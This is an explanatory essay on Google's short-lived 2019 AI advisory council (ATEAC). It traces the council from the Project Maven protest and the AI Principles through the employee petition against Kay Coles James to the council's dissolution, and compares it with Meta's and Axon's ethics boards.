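# Google's 2019 AI ethics council (ATEAC) and the employee petition that preceded its dissolution

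## Why Google created an outside ethics council

The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) was a panel of eight outsiders whom Google appointed in 2019 to advise it on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Google announced the panel on 26 March and ended it on 4 April, before the members had met. In between, one member withdrew and a group of employees petitioned the company to remove another. The episode's lessons about employee power over governance bodies, such as oversight boards and advisory councils, depend a good deal on what kind of body ATEAC was and why Google wanted it. The background to its creation was a different staff protest a year earlier.

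### Project Maven and the staff letter

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it on 26 April 2017 in a memo titled *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. The Pentagon had more video than its analysts could watch, so Work wanted software to review some of it, beginning with footage from the campaign against the Islamic State. The algorithms had to detect objects in a video, classify them and alert an analyst. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, said in a Department of Defense article later in 2017 that the immediate focus was 38 classes of object.

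Google joined in September 2017 on an 18-month contract. According to The Intercept (2018), the company tried to hide its role by working through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. Executives later played down the deal as worth $9 million, though the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

Most Google staff did not know about the company's work on Maven until early 2018, when an employee wrote an unsanctioned post about it on the internal social network. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) draws on interviews with 32 current and former employees to describe what followed. Executives told worried staff that Maven was defensive, but some still feared that it would make drone strikes more lethal and lead to more military deals. One engineer in Ireland, whose work would have enabled later stages of the project, quit. At a company-wide meeting in March 2018, an employee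 who had left the Department of Defense to avoid working on military technology asked how she could tell management that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. Management later held three town halls on the ethics of AI. The protest's organisers made sure that someone asked about Maven at every weekly meeting, and they kept a count of the people who resigned over it.

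They also wrote a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Its opening sentence, which the press would quote most, was "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The letter asked Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

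Signatures accumulated over about two months:

- More than 3,100 by 4 April 2018, dozens of senior engineers among them, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported.
- Nearly 4,000 in May, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018). At that point the company was still defending its work on Maven.
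- More than 4,000 by the start of June, in the count given by Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).
- Nearly 5,000 in the end, by Kowitt's account.

About a dozen employees had resigned by June, and more than 700 academics had signed a letter of their own.

On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven." This was less than the letter had asked for. Google let the contract run for another nine months instead of cancelling it, and The Intercept noted that the company had not committed to turning down other military AI contracts. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after Google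 left, with another company maintaining them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

Most of the activists saw Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract as a win for their letter. Pichai played this down later in 2018, saying "We don't run the company by referendum" and explaining that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. Those people may have included some of the signatories, since senior engineers signed the letter and some had raised concerns internally before most of the company knew about Maven. The timing also supports the activists' view, because Google defended the contract in May and gave up its renewal on the first day of June. Staff pressure probably mattered a great deal, though nobody outside the company can say how much bad press also contributed.

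### The AI Principles and the promise of outside advice

Within days Google had a written policy. In *AI at Google: our principles*, published in June 2018, Google set out seven objectives for its AI work: it should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet scientific standards, and reach only users whose purposes fit the other six. The company also listed four kinds of AI it would not build:

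- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance tools that violate "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

These AI Principles fell short of a ban on "warfare technology". Google said in the same document that it would go on working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Whether the rules would have excluded Maven itself is debatable, because software that sorts drone footage can feed a strike without having injury as its principal purpose. But the Principles did have some weight in the months that followed. In October 2018 Google dropped its bid for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and Fortune (2018) reported that the company gave two reasons: it was unhappy that a single bidder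 would get the whole contract, and it was not sure that the work would fit the Principles. (Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, as Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recounts.)

The staff letter had also asked Google to enforce its policy, but the Principles contained little on enforcement. They mentioned no outside body, only a general intention to work with "a range of stakeholders". In *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed much of the text but objected that Google had not committed itself to independent and transparent review, which left the public to rely on secret internal processes.

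Google responded in December 2018 with a six-month update on the Principles. It described an internal review system with three tiers: a team that made first assessments, a group of senior experts from across its parent company Alphabet, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. The system had handled more than 100 reviews. Most projects had passed, but Google had modified some and held back a few products, including a general-purpose facial recognition tool for outside developers. Google also promised "an external advisory group, comprised of experts from a variety of disciplines," to complement these internal bodies, so it had planned an outside group at least three months before it announced ATEAC in March 2019. This was not quite what EFF had asked for, since a group that advises alongside an internal process need not review that process's decisions.

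Google had turned to outside advisers before ATEAC. In May 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that people could ask search engines to remove certain links about them, and Google set up an advisory council on this "right to be forgotten". Its members included Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, and Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who later joined ATEAC. Two Google executives, Eric Schmidt and David Drummond, also sat on the council, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi Appointed to Google's Advisory Council* (2014). *Google's Advisory Committee Says No to Global Right to be Forgotten* (Price, 2015) reported that the outside members received only expenses and signed no contract or non-disclosure agreement.

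That council finished its work, publishing its report in February 2015 after public meetings in Madrid, Rome, Paris, Warsaw, Berlin, London and finally Brussels (Valcke, 2014, *Right to be forgotten*). The report had "no legal standing at all" (SCL, 2015, *Google Advisory Council Reports on RtbF*), and on the most contested point it supported Google's existing practice of removing links only within the European Union. By Härting's count, only three of the eight outside members did not add a dissent (Härting, 2015, *Final Report by Advisory Council to Google on “Right to be Forgotten”*). Google therefore had some reason to think that a panel of opinionated outsiders could produce a usable report, at least when a court had already settled what the question was.

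### What ATEAC was to do

Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, announced the new council on 26 March 2019 at a conference in San Francisco. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named the eight members:

| Member | Position in March 2019 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Behavioural economics and privacy |
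| Bubacarr Bah | Senior researcher, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa | Applied and computational mathematics |
| Joanna Bryson | Associate professor, University of Bath | Psychology, AI and AI ethics |
| William J. Burns | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Foreign policy and diplomacy |
| De Kai | Professor, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Natural language processing, music technology and machine learning |
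| Luciano Floridi | Professor, University of Oxford | Philosophy and digital ethics |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive of Trumbull, a drone and automation company | Industrial engineering and unmanned systems |
| Kay Coles James | President, Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank | Public policy |

The council was to serve during 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. It would consider the hardest questions that arose under the AI Principles, such as those about facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Members would speak for themselves, not their institutions. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. According to VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019), the report was planned for the end of the year at the latest.

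The announcement said little about the council's powers, but its role was advisory. Members would provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work". Google did not offer them a veto over any product or contract, and it did not undertake to follow their recommendations or to explain why when it ignored them. The planned report was to be Google's own summary, and the company did not say whether members could attach dissents, as their predecessors had in 2015. Bryson, one of the members, wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, a blog post published after the council had ended: "There was never meant to be executive control of Google by the council" (Bryson, 2019). She also rejected the label "ethics board", which was common in public discussion of the group. In her view, the point was to gather people who knew different things, so not every member needed to know about ethics, or about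 machine learning.

Bryson is the main source on the planned agenda of the first meeting. Google had drafted a policy on facial recognition and wanted the council to "stress test" it. The members were to spend a day on this, at least a quarter of the total time Google expected from them. The topic fits the December update, in which Google had held back its facial recognition tool until it had worked through the policy questions. Bryson planned to ask whether the draft covered other ways of learning about individuals from data, such as their posture, the sound of their speech and laughter, or how they use a pen on a tablet.

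Walker had described a looser arrangement on stage, saying Google wanted to meet the members first and "see what agenda they want to set" (The Japan Times, 2019). Perhaps Google meant to set the first agenda and leave the later ones open. Either way, the council would have seen a real policy while it was still a draft, when advice is most likely to change it.

VentureBeat interpreted the launch as an attempt to fend off criticism of private AI work, and noted that Amazon and Microsoft had made AI ethics announcements just before it. Bryson, however, told KQED in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that she did not believe Google wanted the members as "a poster on a wall". She also thought that firms like Google worry about liability and want to be able to show that they tried to build their products properly. Her reading and VentureBeat's can both be right,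 because a company worried about liability can use both serious outside criticism and a public record of having sought it.

### How Google chose the members

Two accounts exist of how Google arrived at these eight people, and they rest on very different evidence.

Bryson's account comes from Google staff, who told her that the company had used four criteria. It looked for people who:

- knew things that Google did not know or do in-house;
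- differed from one another across broad spectrums, with nobody standing for a particular class of people;
- would be forceful, articulate and critical, and say what they thought regardless of the consequences;
- could nevertheless sit at a table, listen, and change their minds when they learned something new.

The other account is conjecture. *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council*, published in MIT Technology Review on 1 April 2019, suggested that the council, and the inclusion of James and Gibbens in particular, "may in fact have been designed to appease Google's right-wing critics." Its evidence was that Pichai met President Donald Trump at about the time of the announcement. Trump tweeted afterwards that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military" and that the two had discussed "political fairness". The article cited neither a document nor a source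 inside Google to support the link.

The conjecture is weak as an explanation of why the council existed, because Google had promised an outside group in December. It is more plausible as an explanation of why James and Gibbens were appointed. James led a prominent conservative think tank, and the biography in Google (2019) lists long service in Republican administrations but no work on technology. Gibbens had been an Air Force engineer before she founded a company that worked partly for the defence sector, which made her a pointed choice so soon after Maven. Still, the criteria that Bryson reports would justify choosing both women without any political motive, since James widened the range of political opinion on the panel and Gibbens had first-hand knowledge of military drones. But a company looking for political cover could have described its choice in the same words. Bryson's information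 also came from people with an interest in defending the selection, and she had been selected herself.

The members did not choose one another, and Google was slow to tell them who the others were. Bryson recalls that when an email "finally revealed" the names, she was too busy to look into them. She looked into the members she did not know only after the protests on social media had begun.

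## From announcement to dissolution, 26 March to 4 April 2019

### The first objections

Google published the eight names on Tuesday 26 March. PinkNews' *Google appoints ‘transphobic’ conservative to AI ethics board* (2019) reported that by the next day Twitter users were asking why Google wanted advice on responsibility from Kay Coles James, the head of an organisation that opposed LGBT rights.

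When someone asked council member Joanna Bryson about James, she replied that she knew "worse about one of the other people", without naming the person. She added that she had challenged Google before about some of its associations, and that the company had said it needed diversity "in order to be convincing to society broadly, e.g. the GOP" (the Republican Party). This is some evidence that politics played a part in the choice of James, and it comes from a member who later defended the council. But Bryson was describing Google's associations in general and did not specifically explain why the company chose James.

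Employees also expressed anger on Google's internal message boards. Common Dreams' *Google Urged to Boot 'Anti-LGBTQ and Anti-Immigrant' Right-Winger From AI Ethics Council* quotes a Verge report on the posts, in which staff called James "intolerant" and the Heritage Foundation "amazingly wrong" on climate change, immigration and LGBTQ equality. Some called the decision to include her "horribly negligent or outright malicious". One wrote that she did not deserve "a Google-legitimized platform", and an employee who helped draft the later petition confirmed that post to MIT Technology Review.

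On Saturday 30 March Alessandro Acquisti, the privacy researcher from Carnegie Mellon, announced on Twitter that he would not join the council. He wrote that he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI, but did not believe the council was "the right forum for me to engage in this important work". He declined to say more, according to *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019). The timing suggests that he objected to James, but he did not name her or any other member, and he may have had doubts about the council as a whole. He also said he was declining an invitation, although Google had listed him as a member four days earlier.

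### What James had said

Most of the criticism rested on James's public statements. The Washington Examiner reprinted two tweets she had posted in the week before the announcement.

On 20 March she wrote that Heritage would criticise the concept of gender identity at a United Nations meeting on the status of women, because "powerful nations are pressing for the radical redefining of sex." She argued that if those nations could change the definition of women to include men, they could erase efforts to empower women. On 21 March she attacked the Equality Act, a bill in Congress that would ban discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. She said it would shut down businesses and charities, politicise medicine, endanger parental rights, and "open every female bathroom and sports team to biological males."

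Heritage also took this position, arguing that the bill would penalise people for their beliefs about marriage and sex. Its examples included a Colorado baker whom a same-sex couple had sued for refusing to make their wedding cake. Jerry Nadler, the Democratic chair of the House Judiciary Committee, replied at a hearing on 2 April that no federal law explicitly protected people from losing jobs, homes or medical care because they were gay or transgender.

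James had made two statements on immigration in February. In the first (Heritage Foundation, 2019), she said that a spending deal in Congress gave too little money to secure the border and urged President Trump to address a "humanitarian and security crisis" there. In the second (Heritage Foundation, *Kay Coles James*, 2019), made a day later when Trump declared a national emergency, she described caravans of thousands of migrants who intended to enter illegally or to exploit "legal loopholes like our broken asylum system", and cartels that trafficked drugs, guns and people. She called the declaration constitutional but warned that it set a dangerous precedent. In an undated tweet that PinkNews quoted, she also said that thousands of "illegal aliens, dangerous criminals, drug smugglers and sex traffickers" crossed the border every day.

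The petitioners would call James "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". The first two labels have considerable support in her record. She had publicly opposed the legal recognition of gender identity twice in one week, and she opposed a bill that would have protected gay and transgender people from discrimination. She and Heritage saw this as defending women, parents and religious believers, so they disputed the labels more than the positions behind them. The evidence that she was anti-immigrant is weaker. Her February statements concerned illegal entry, asylum rules and trafficking. She did not object in them to legal immigration, though she did describe migrants at the border mainly as a threat. James later denied being anti-immigrant or anti-LGBTQ in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019).

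### The petition of 1 April

On Monday 1 April a group of employees calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter on Medium. One of the organisers, an engineer, spoke to CNN for *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* (2019) but asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. The engineer was more "very disappointed" than angry, having once felt that Google "had the backs of trans employees". Staff had already been harassed for arguing against a 2017 memo in which James Damore, a Google engineer, attributed the company's gender gap to biology. Kowitt notes that trans and queer employees suffered most.

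The petition began with James's record, citing her tweets. The organisers wrote that Google, in choosing her, had put "proximity to power" ahead of the welfare of immigrants and of transgender and other LGBTQ people. They also pointed out that Google had announced the appointment just before the International Transgender Day of Visibility on 31 March.

The organisers then connected her record to AI, arguing that the technology's harms "are not evenly distributed, and follow historical patterns of discrimination and exclusion." They cited AI that does not recognise trans people, does not "hear" more feminine voices, or does not "see" women of colour. They also cited systems that could hurt people even when working as intended, such as those used for police surveillance, profiling immigrants, or automating weapons. In both cases, they said, the most marginalised people faced the greatest risk.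 The employee who spoke to MIT Technology Review said more bluntly that AI fails for "exactly the populations that the Heritage Foundation's policies are already aiming to harm."

The council was going to start with facial recognition, which strengthens this part of the argument. If software labels a trans woman as male, whether that counts as an error depends on what one thinks the categories mean, and James had contested their meaning on 20 March. Her views on gender were therefore relevant to the council's work. Still, she would have been one of eight members of an advisory body, so the petitioners could not easily show that her presence would make any product worse.

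The organisers also said that the person who took credit for choosing James had defended the decision by saying she was there to ensure "diversity of thought". Gay City News' *Google Employees Slam Heritage Foundation Prez’s New Role* quotes their reply that this was "a weaponization of the language of diversity". They wrote that by appointing James, Google endorsed her views and implied that hers was "a valid perspective worthy of inclusion in its decision making."

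The central question was whether asking for someone's advice endorses their opinions. Google had said the members spoke only for themselves, and companies often consult people they disagree with. The petitioners thought this case was different because, in their view, James was "committed to trans erasure", and a company could not support its trans employees while giving such a person a role in AI ethics. Anyone who saw her position as an ordinary conservative one would probably not accept this argument, even if they agreed with everything the petition said about the harms of AI.

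The petition made two demands, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* reproduces:

- Google should remove James from ATEAC.
- A project to make AI put "justice over profit" should "place representatives from vulnerable communities at the center of decision-making."

The first demand was a specific request that Google could meet in a day, but the second was much broader, and the organisers did not say who would choose the representatives or what powers they would have. The second demand reflected an older complaint. Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google engineer who signed the petition, told Kowitt that employees had been asking the company to include marginalised people and staff in its discussions of AI, and that Google had done the opposite. Neither demand was for Google to abolish the council.

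### The objection to Dyan Gibbens

Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, whose company Trumbull developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week* (Adams, 2019) reported that the choice of a drone executive revived the argument about military work in the same month that Google's contract for Project Maven expired. Military uses of AI were among the topics the council might take up, according to a Vox extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019), so part of the worry was that Gibbens might advise Google on whether to enter a market where she did business.

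This objection drew far less attention than the one to James. The petitioners called for only James to be removed, even though they listed automated weapons among the harms of AI and the Maven protest a year earlier had attracted thousands of signatures.

### How the members responded

Luciano Floridi, the Oxford philosopher, agreed with the petitioners' main point, that James should not be on the council. In a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), he called the decision to ask for her advice "a grave error" and said that Google had "misjudged what it means to have representative views". He hoped she would resign and had personally recommended that Google remove her. If neither happened, he wrote, the members would have to ask what the right moral stance was.

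He decided to stay for the time being. He said that he had not known in advance who the other members would be and wished Google had never asked James, but he still thought the council was a good idea. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) quotes his plan to "double my efforts" in support of reason and tolerance. He said that resigning might become the only option if he failed to make a difference, but he was not convinced that he should resign before trying.

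Bryson also stayed, for somewhat different reasons. She described herself as a liberal and told the Associated Press that political diversity on the panel made sense. She did not think "bullying and shunning" solved anything, and she told The Register that she would have tried to persuade James of her own views in meetings. She thought one could agree that promoting "agendas of hate" was wrong and still think that including James might have been the least bad option, if the aim was global influence on something important.

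But Bryson also criticised Google. "I don't think they have done a very good job. And they know it," she told the Telegraph, in remarks that Adams quotes. She objected to the company's lack of transparency and its poor communication with its own employees. She had assumed that Google had good reasons for its choices and wanted it to explain them, whereas Floridi had already concluded that one of those choices was wrong. Some people on Twitter criticised Bryson harshly for staying on the council.

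James did not respond publicly during the nine days, and Heritage did not answer reporters' requests for comment. Bubacarr Bah, William Burns, De Kai and Gibbens also seem to have said nothing in public about the dispute.

Acquisti was the only member who publicly withdrew, although Boing Boing wrote of "high-profile resignations from the board". Bergen (2019), in *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*, counted one person who had declined the invitation. The other seven were still members when Google ended the council.

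### The last days

The number of signatures grew quickly. MIT Technology Review's count on the evening of 1 April is the most useful early one because it has a stated time and separates employees from outsiders. The organisers had given CNN a higher figure for employees earlier that day, but it may have included some outsiders. By the end, nearly 2,500 employees had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) gives the most exact late figure, and Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019) gives the organisers' final tally.

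| Date | Google employees | Other signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April, midday | More than 900 | Dozens | Organisers, in CNN |
| 1 April, 5:30 pm Eastern time | 855 | 143 | MIT Technology Review |
| 4 April | More than 2,300 | More than 300 | Organisers, in Axios |
| Latest count | 2,476 | Not given | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre |

More employees, over 4,000, had signed the Maven letter, but gathering those signatures took about two months. The walkout of late 2018, in which 20,000 Google employees protested against the company's handling of sexual harassment, was also larger than the petition, but the petition had a narrower focus on one outside adviser.

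Google said little publicly during the controversy. It did not respond to questions from CNN, Fortune, the Washington Examiner or Gay City News, leaving the members to defend the council themselves. Before Google dissolved the council, a source told Axios that the company planned to keep James.

On Thursday 4 April, Vox reported that Google was cancelling the whole council. The company confirmed this in a statement that it also added to the top of its original announcement. "It's become clear that in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted," Google wrote, adding that it was ending the council and "going back to the drawing board". It promised to continue working responsibly on AI and to find "different ways of getting outside opinions on these topics." The statement did not mention James, the petition or Acquisti, and Google did not explain what it meant by "the current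 environment".

The organisers treated the decision as a victory, tweeting "ATEAC is over, and we did this together" in a message that Common Dreams (2019) reprinted. James lost her seat only because Google dissolved the whole council, and the company had made no commitment to give vulnerable communities a role in its decisions.

Bryson had expected Google either to defend its choice of members or to correct it. She wrote on Twitter that people had warned her the company "would actually just bail", and that she had not believed them. On 5 April she conceded that "the people who called me naive were right."

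## Competing explanations of the council's end

The petitioners asked Google to remove one member, and Google abolished the whole council. That outcome could support three claims about employees' power: that they could block an appointment, shape a council, or end one.

The evidence best supports the claim that employees could end a council, although the organisers never asked for that. The claim that employees could block an appointment is only half right, because James never served, but Google closed the whole council instead of removing her. There is hardly any evidence that employees could shape a council, and Google offered them no part in designing a successor when it closed ATEAC.

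### What caused the dissolution

Reporters mostly treated the staff protest as the cause. The Associated Press article that KQED carried described Google as bowing to the backlash, and Kantrowitz wrote in *How Silicon Valley’s Angry Right-Wing Sends Its Message To Washington, DC* that protests "torpedoed" the council. Google dissolved the council three days after the petition appeared, while employees were still signing, which fits this explanation. Google had also given way to its staff earlier, over Maven and in changing its policies after the 2018 walkout.

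But Google faced other pressures. Acquisti left two days before the petition appeared, so the petition cannot explain his exit. The remaining seven members could still have met, but his departure made it harder for them to stay. Members were "swamped with demands" to justify remaining, according to a Vox passage that Common Dreams quoted, and Floridi had already said publicly that he might have to reconsider. If two or three more had left, the panel would have included James and few of her critics, and Google would have had difficulty presenting it as balanced.

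Press coverage added to the council's trouble. Bloomberg's *Google AI Ethics Council Is Falling Apart After a Week* appeared when only about 500 employees had signed the petition, and it warned that the council's collapse might hurt Google's chances of winning more military cloud contracts. The effect of the press is difficult to separate from that of the petition, since much of the coverage was about the petition.

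Far fewer outsiders than employees signed the petition, but the outsiders included prominent academics. Google wanted the council to be credible to such academics, and would probably have had to recruit any replacement members from the same circles.

These pressures help explain why Google could not easily keep the council, but not why it abolished it instead of dropping James. One possible reason is that dropping her alone would have angered conservatives, who, Bloomberg suggested, could see her appointment as a sign that Google was listening to them. In January 2019, Republican members of Congress had accused Pichai of misleading them about whether Google manually altered search results. Kantrowitz also reported that Republicans were considering changes to Section 230, the law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post.

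The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. If Google did hope to avoid a conservative backlash, it failed. James asked how the company could now expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left". The Heritage Foundation's *Google Caves to the Intolerant Left, Betraying Its Own Ideals* (2019) called the decision "spineless" and blamed it on the staff protest.

The petition was probably the largest single cause. Google had not changed course after several days of criticism on social media, and it might well have gone ahead with seven members if its employees had not organised. But its decision to abolish the council instead of removing a member probably had more to do with the political risk and the danger of further resignations than with the petition. The council was also easier to give up because it had not met or published anything.

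Google's closing statement is compatible with all of these causes. The company admitted that the council could not work as planned and that it still needed outside opinions. But by blaming "the current environment", it avoided admitting that it had chosen badly, that it had told its staff too little, or that the petitioners were right about James.

Ben Wagner, an AI researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, told the Associated Press that Google's decision to close the council reflected a broader public understanding that ethics boards need a framework for accountability. He may be right about the public mood, but the petitioners mainly objected to James, and Google gave no sign that it had closed ATEAC because the council lacked accountability.

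### A victory over ethics washing

Many supporters of the petition thought ending the council was good in itself. Common Dreams reported that Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher who had opposed Maven and helped lead the walkout, praised the people demanding a tech ethics centred on "justice, not ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry". Ethics washing means using ethical principles or boards for public relations without letting them constrain decisions. Wagner also applied the term to ATEAC and added that companies do this to avoid regulation.

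The argument is roughly that a council with no power to refuse anything still lets a company use its members' reputations. Google could have pointed to eight distinguished advisers whenever someone questioned its AI work, then done what it would have done anyway. Employees took that benefit away by making it embarrassing to sit on the council. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its own work on Maven, told the Associated Press that companies which set up oversight with no authority to restrain them seem to be "doing it for the press of it all".

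In a collection of expert responses that MIT Technology Review published after the council ended, Os Keyes, a PhD student at the University of Washington, drew the lesson that "direct organizing works". Keyes had no advice for Google, saying it was behaving as corporations are meant to behave. Keyes instead urged people outside the company to press their representatives about AI regulation and lobbying, and people inside to ask outsiders what they needed.

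The petitioners' own demands are the best argument against reading ATEAC as only a public relations exercise. Removing James would have made such an exercise more respectable, so the demands make more sense if the organisers thought a council with better members could do some good. Nor can anyone show that Google would have ignored the council's advice, because the council never gave any. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought that company ethics efforts were on the whole "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", though he said the proof would lie in the implementation.

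Even if the council was ethics washing, as critics charged, ending it was a limited victory. Google lost some favourable publicity but accepted no new constraint on its decisions.

### Intolerance of a conservative view

James wrote in the Washington Post the following week that she had joined the council to offer a conservative perspective and to test her thinking against people who might disagree with her. The invitation had reassured her because Heritage used Google search and YouTube to reach its audience and was concerned by reports that Google suppressed conservative voices.

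She compared the employees' hostility to what she had faced in 1961, when, at age 12, she was among the first black pupils at a white school in Richmond, Virginia. White pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She thought it odd that employees would call a black woman who grew up fighting segregation a bigot. She also regretted that the other members would not get to question her about the apparent contradiction between her policy views and her "unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family".

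There is a good case for having someone like her on such a council. Google's products serve conservatives as well as liberals, and if only liberals examine a policy, they may miss some of its flaws. A panel of eight advisers without a veto is also a fairly safe place to hear views that most of the staff reject. Some Google employees shared her perception of intolerance. Kantrowitz quoted one who wrote anonymously that joining a Republican mailing list at the company meant "putting a target on your own back".

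The petitioners could reply that they objected to what James had said and done, not to conservatism as such. An employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that James was more than a conservative voice, calling her "a reactionary who denies trans people exist". In her article, James answered the labels with her life story and a general statement of acceptance, but did not discuss her tweets about gender identity or the Equality Act.

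Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher at Data & Society, said in the expert responses that politically marginal groups were likely to suffer the worst harms from automated decisions, and that Google had put "viewpoint diversity" ahead of thinking about how to govern the technology justly.

It is hard to say whether the petitioners would have accepted a different conservative, because Google never offered them one. James's claim that a chance for debate was lost is stronger. Google was also partly responsible for that loss, since it could have defended her appointment to its own staff but said very little.

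### The lost review of facial recognition

Bryson had in mind a more specific loss, the day the council was going to spend on Google's draft policy for facial recognition. After the council ended, she asked people at Google who they thought she was and what they thought she could have done, to find out how realistic their expectations were and so whether the loss was real. She concluded that Google had put together the council it wanted, and that the members would have tested the policy well and might even have agreed on something for Google to act on.

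She thought that although governments decide what is legal, technology companies had a responsibility to act at once on what they learned, without waiting for legislation. On this view, a company's internal policy is one of the main protections people have in the meantime, and outside criticism of a draft is valuable even if the critics cannot veto it. She wrote that everyone would be "less safe next month" than if the council had met, especially the disadvantaged communities in whose name people had attacked it.

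This argument is uncomfortable for the petitioners because it uses their own concern for the people AI harms to judge the outcome. But "less safe next month" seems too strong. Google was already holding back its facial recognition tool before the council existed, and it could still show the draft policy to outside experts one at a time. A petitioner might also doubt that James would have improved a policy on software that classifies people by sex. Bryson herself wrote "We'll never know" about what the council might have achieved. Google clearly lost an early and inexpensive chance to hear criticism from people it did not employ.

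### A council without authority

Several of the experts who responded in MIT Technology Review thought that the council had been badly designed, whoever sat on it:

- Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that ethics boards need public accountability and "real oversight authority". Companies should also publish how they select members and what the board's responsibilities are.
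- Evan Selinger, a philosopher at Rochester Institute of Technology, traced the problem to the AI Principles. He thought that Google could interpret them flexibly enough to spare its long-term growth plans, and that their enforcement was poorly defined. A board would help more if it had firm powers and was itself accountable.
- Irina Raicu, who directed the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, criticised the lack of published selection criteria. She also thought that four meetings a year were too few to change the course of research or products.
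- Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted the council to have authority to say no to projects, under a framework based on international human rights law. He would have excluded anyone with a discriminatory record.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) offers a way to test these criticisms through five questions that a company must answer when it creates a board. Its most frequent example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram and was then the only ethics board able to make binding decisions.

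| Design question | ATEAC | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| What responsibilities does it have? | Advising on hard questions under the AI Principles | Ruling on decisions about content |
| What is its legal structure? | Outsiders whom Google convened and could dismiss | A separate company, funded through a trust that Meta finances |
| Who sits on it? | Eight people whom Google chose | 22 people; a formation committee appointed the first members |
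| How does it decide, and do its decisions bind? | Advice only; no published voting rules | Majority vote; it can override Meta's content decisions |
| What resources does it have? | No announced budget or staff | $20 million a year |

ATEAC does badly on all five questions, which supports the critics' view that it would have had little power over Google. But most of the design criticism is less convincing as an explanation of why the council ended, because Google closed ATEAC before anyone could find out whether four meetings were enough or whether the company would follow its advice.

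Who sits on the board matters far more here. Schuett and colleagues warn that poor first appointments can threaten the whole board's survival. They write that ATEAC's two controversial members contributed to its failure, although the petitioners had asked Google to remove only James. They suggest that companies will often do better to let a formation committee choose the first members. ATEAC's legal structure also mattered, because it let Google close the council without anyone else's consent.

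Giving ATEAC more authority might even have made the dispute worse. Employees who objected to James as an adviser would have objected more if she had had a vote on which products Google could release. Publishing the selection criteria might have helped, as Raicu suggested, but the petitioners had already rejected the "diversity of thought" defence.

Schuett and colleagues also expect many companies to oppose a board with binding powers, because it would undermine the companies' own powers. The realistic alternative to a weak council may often be no council. If so, it matters how much influence an advisory board can have.

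### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics advisory board that lasted for several years. The board met officially only twice a year, less often than Google planned for ATEAC, but members also had contact with the company between meetings. Axon paid the members, the Policing Project at New York University's law school gave them staff support, and the board published reports.

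Axon's AI ethics board also had some influence. Nine members gave examples in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022): Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media, and promoted legislation on licence plate readers. The members had known from the start that they were "advisory only", and Axon had sometimes rejected their advice.

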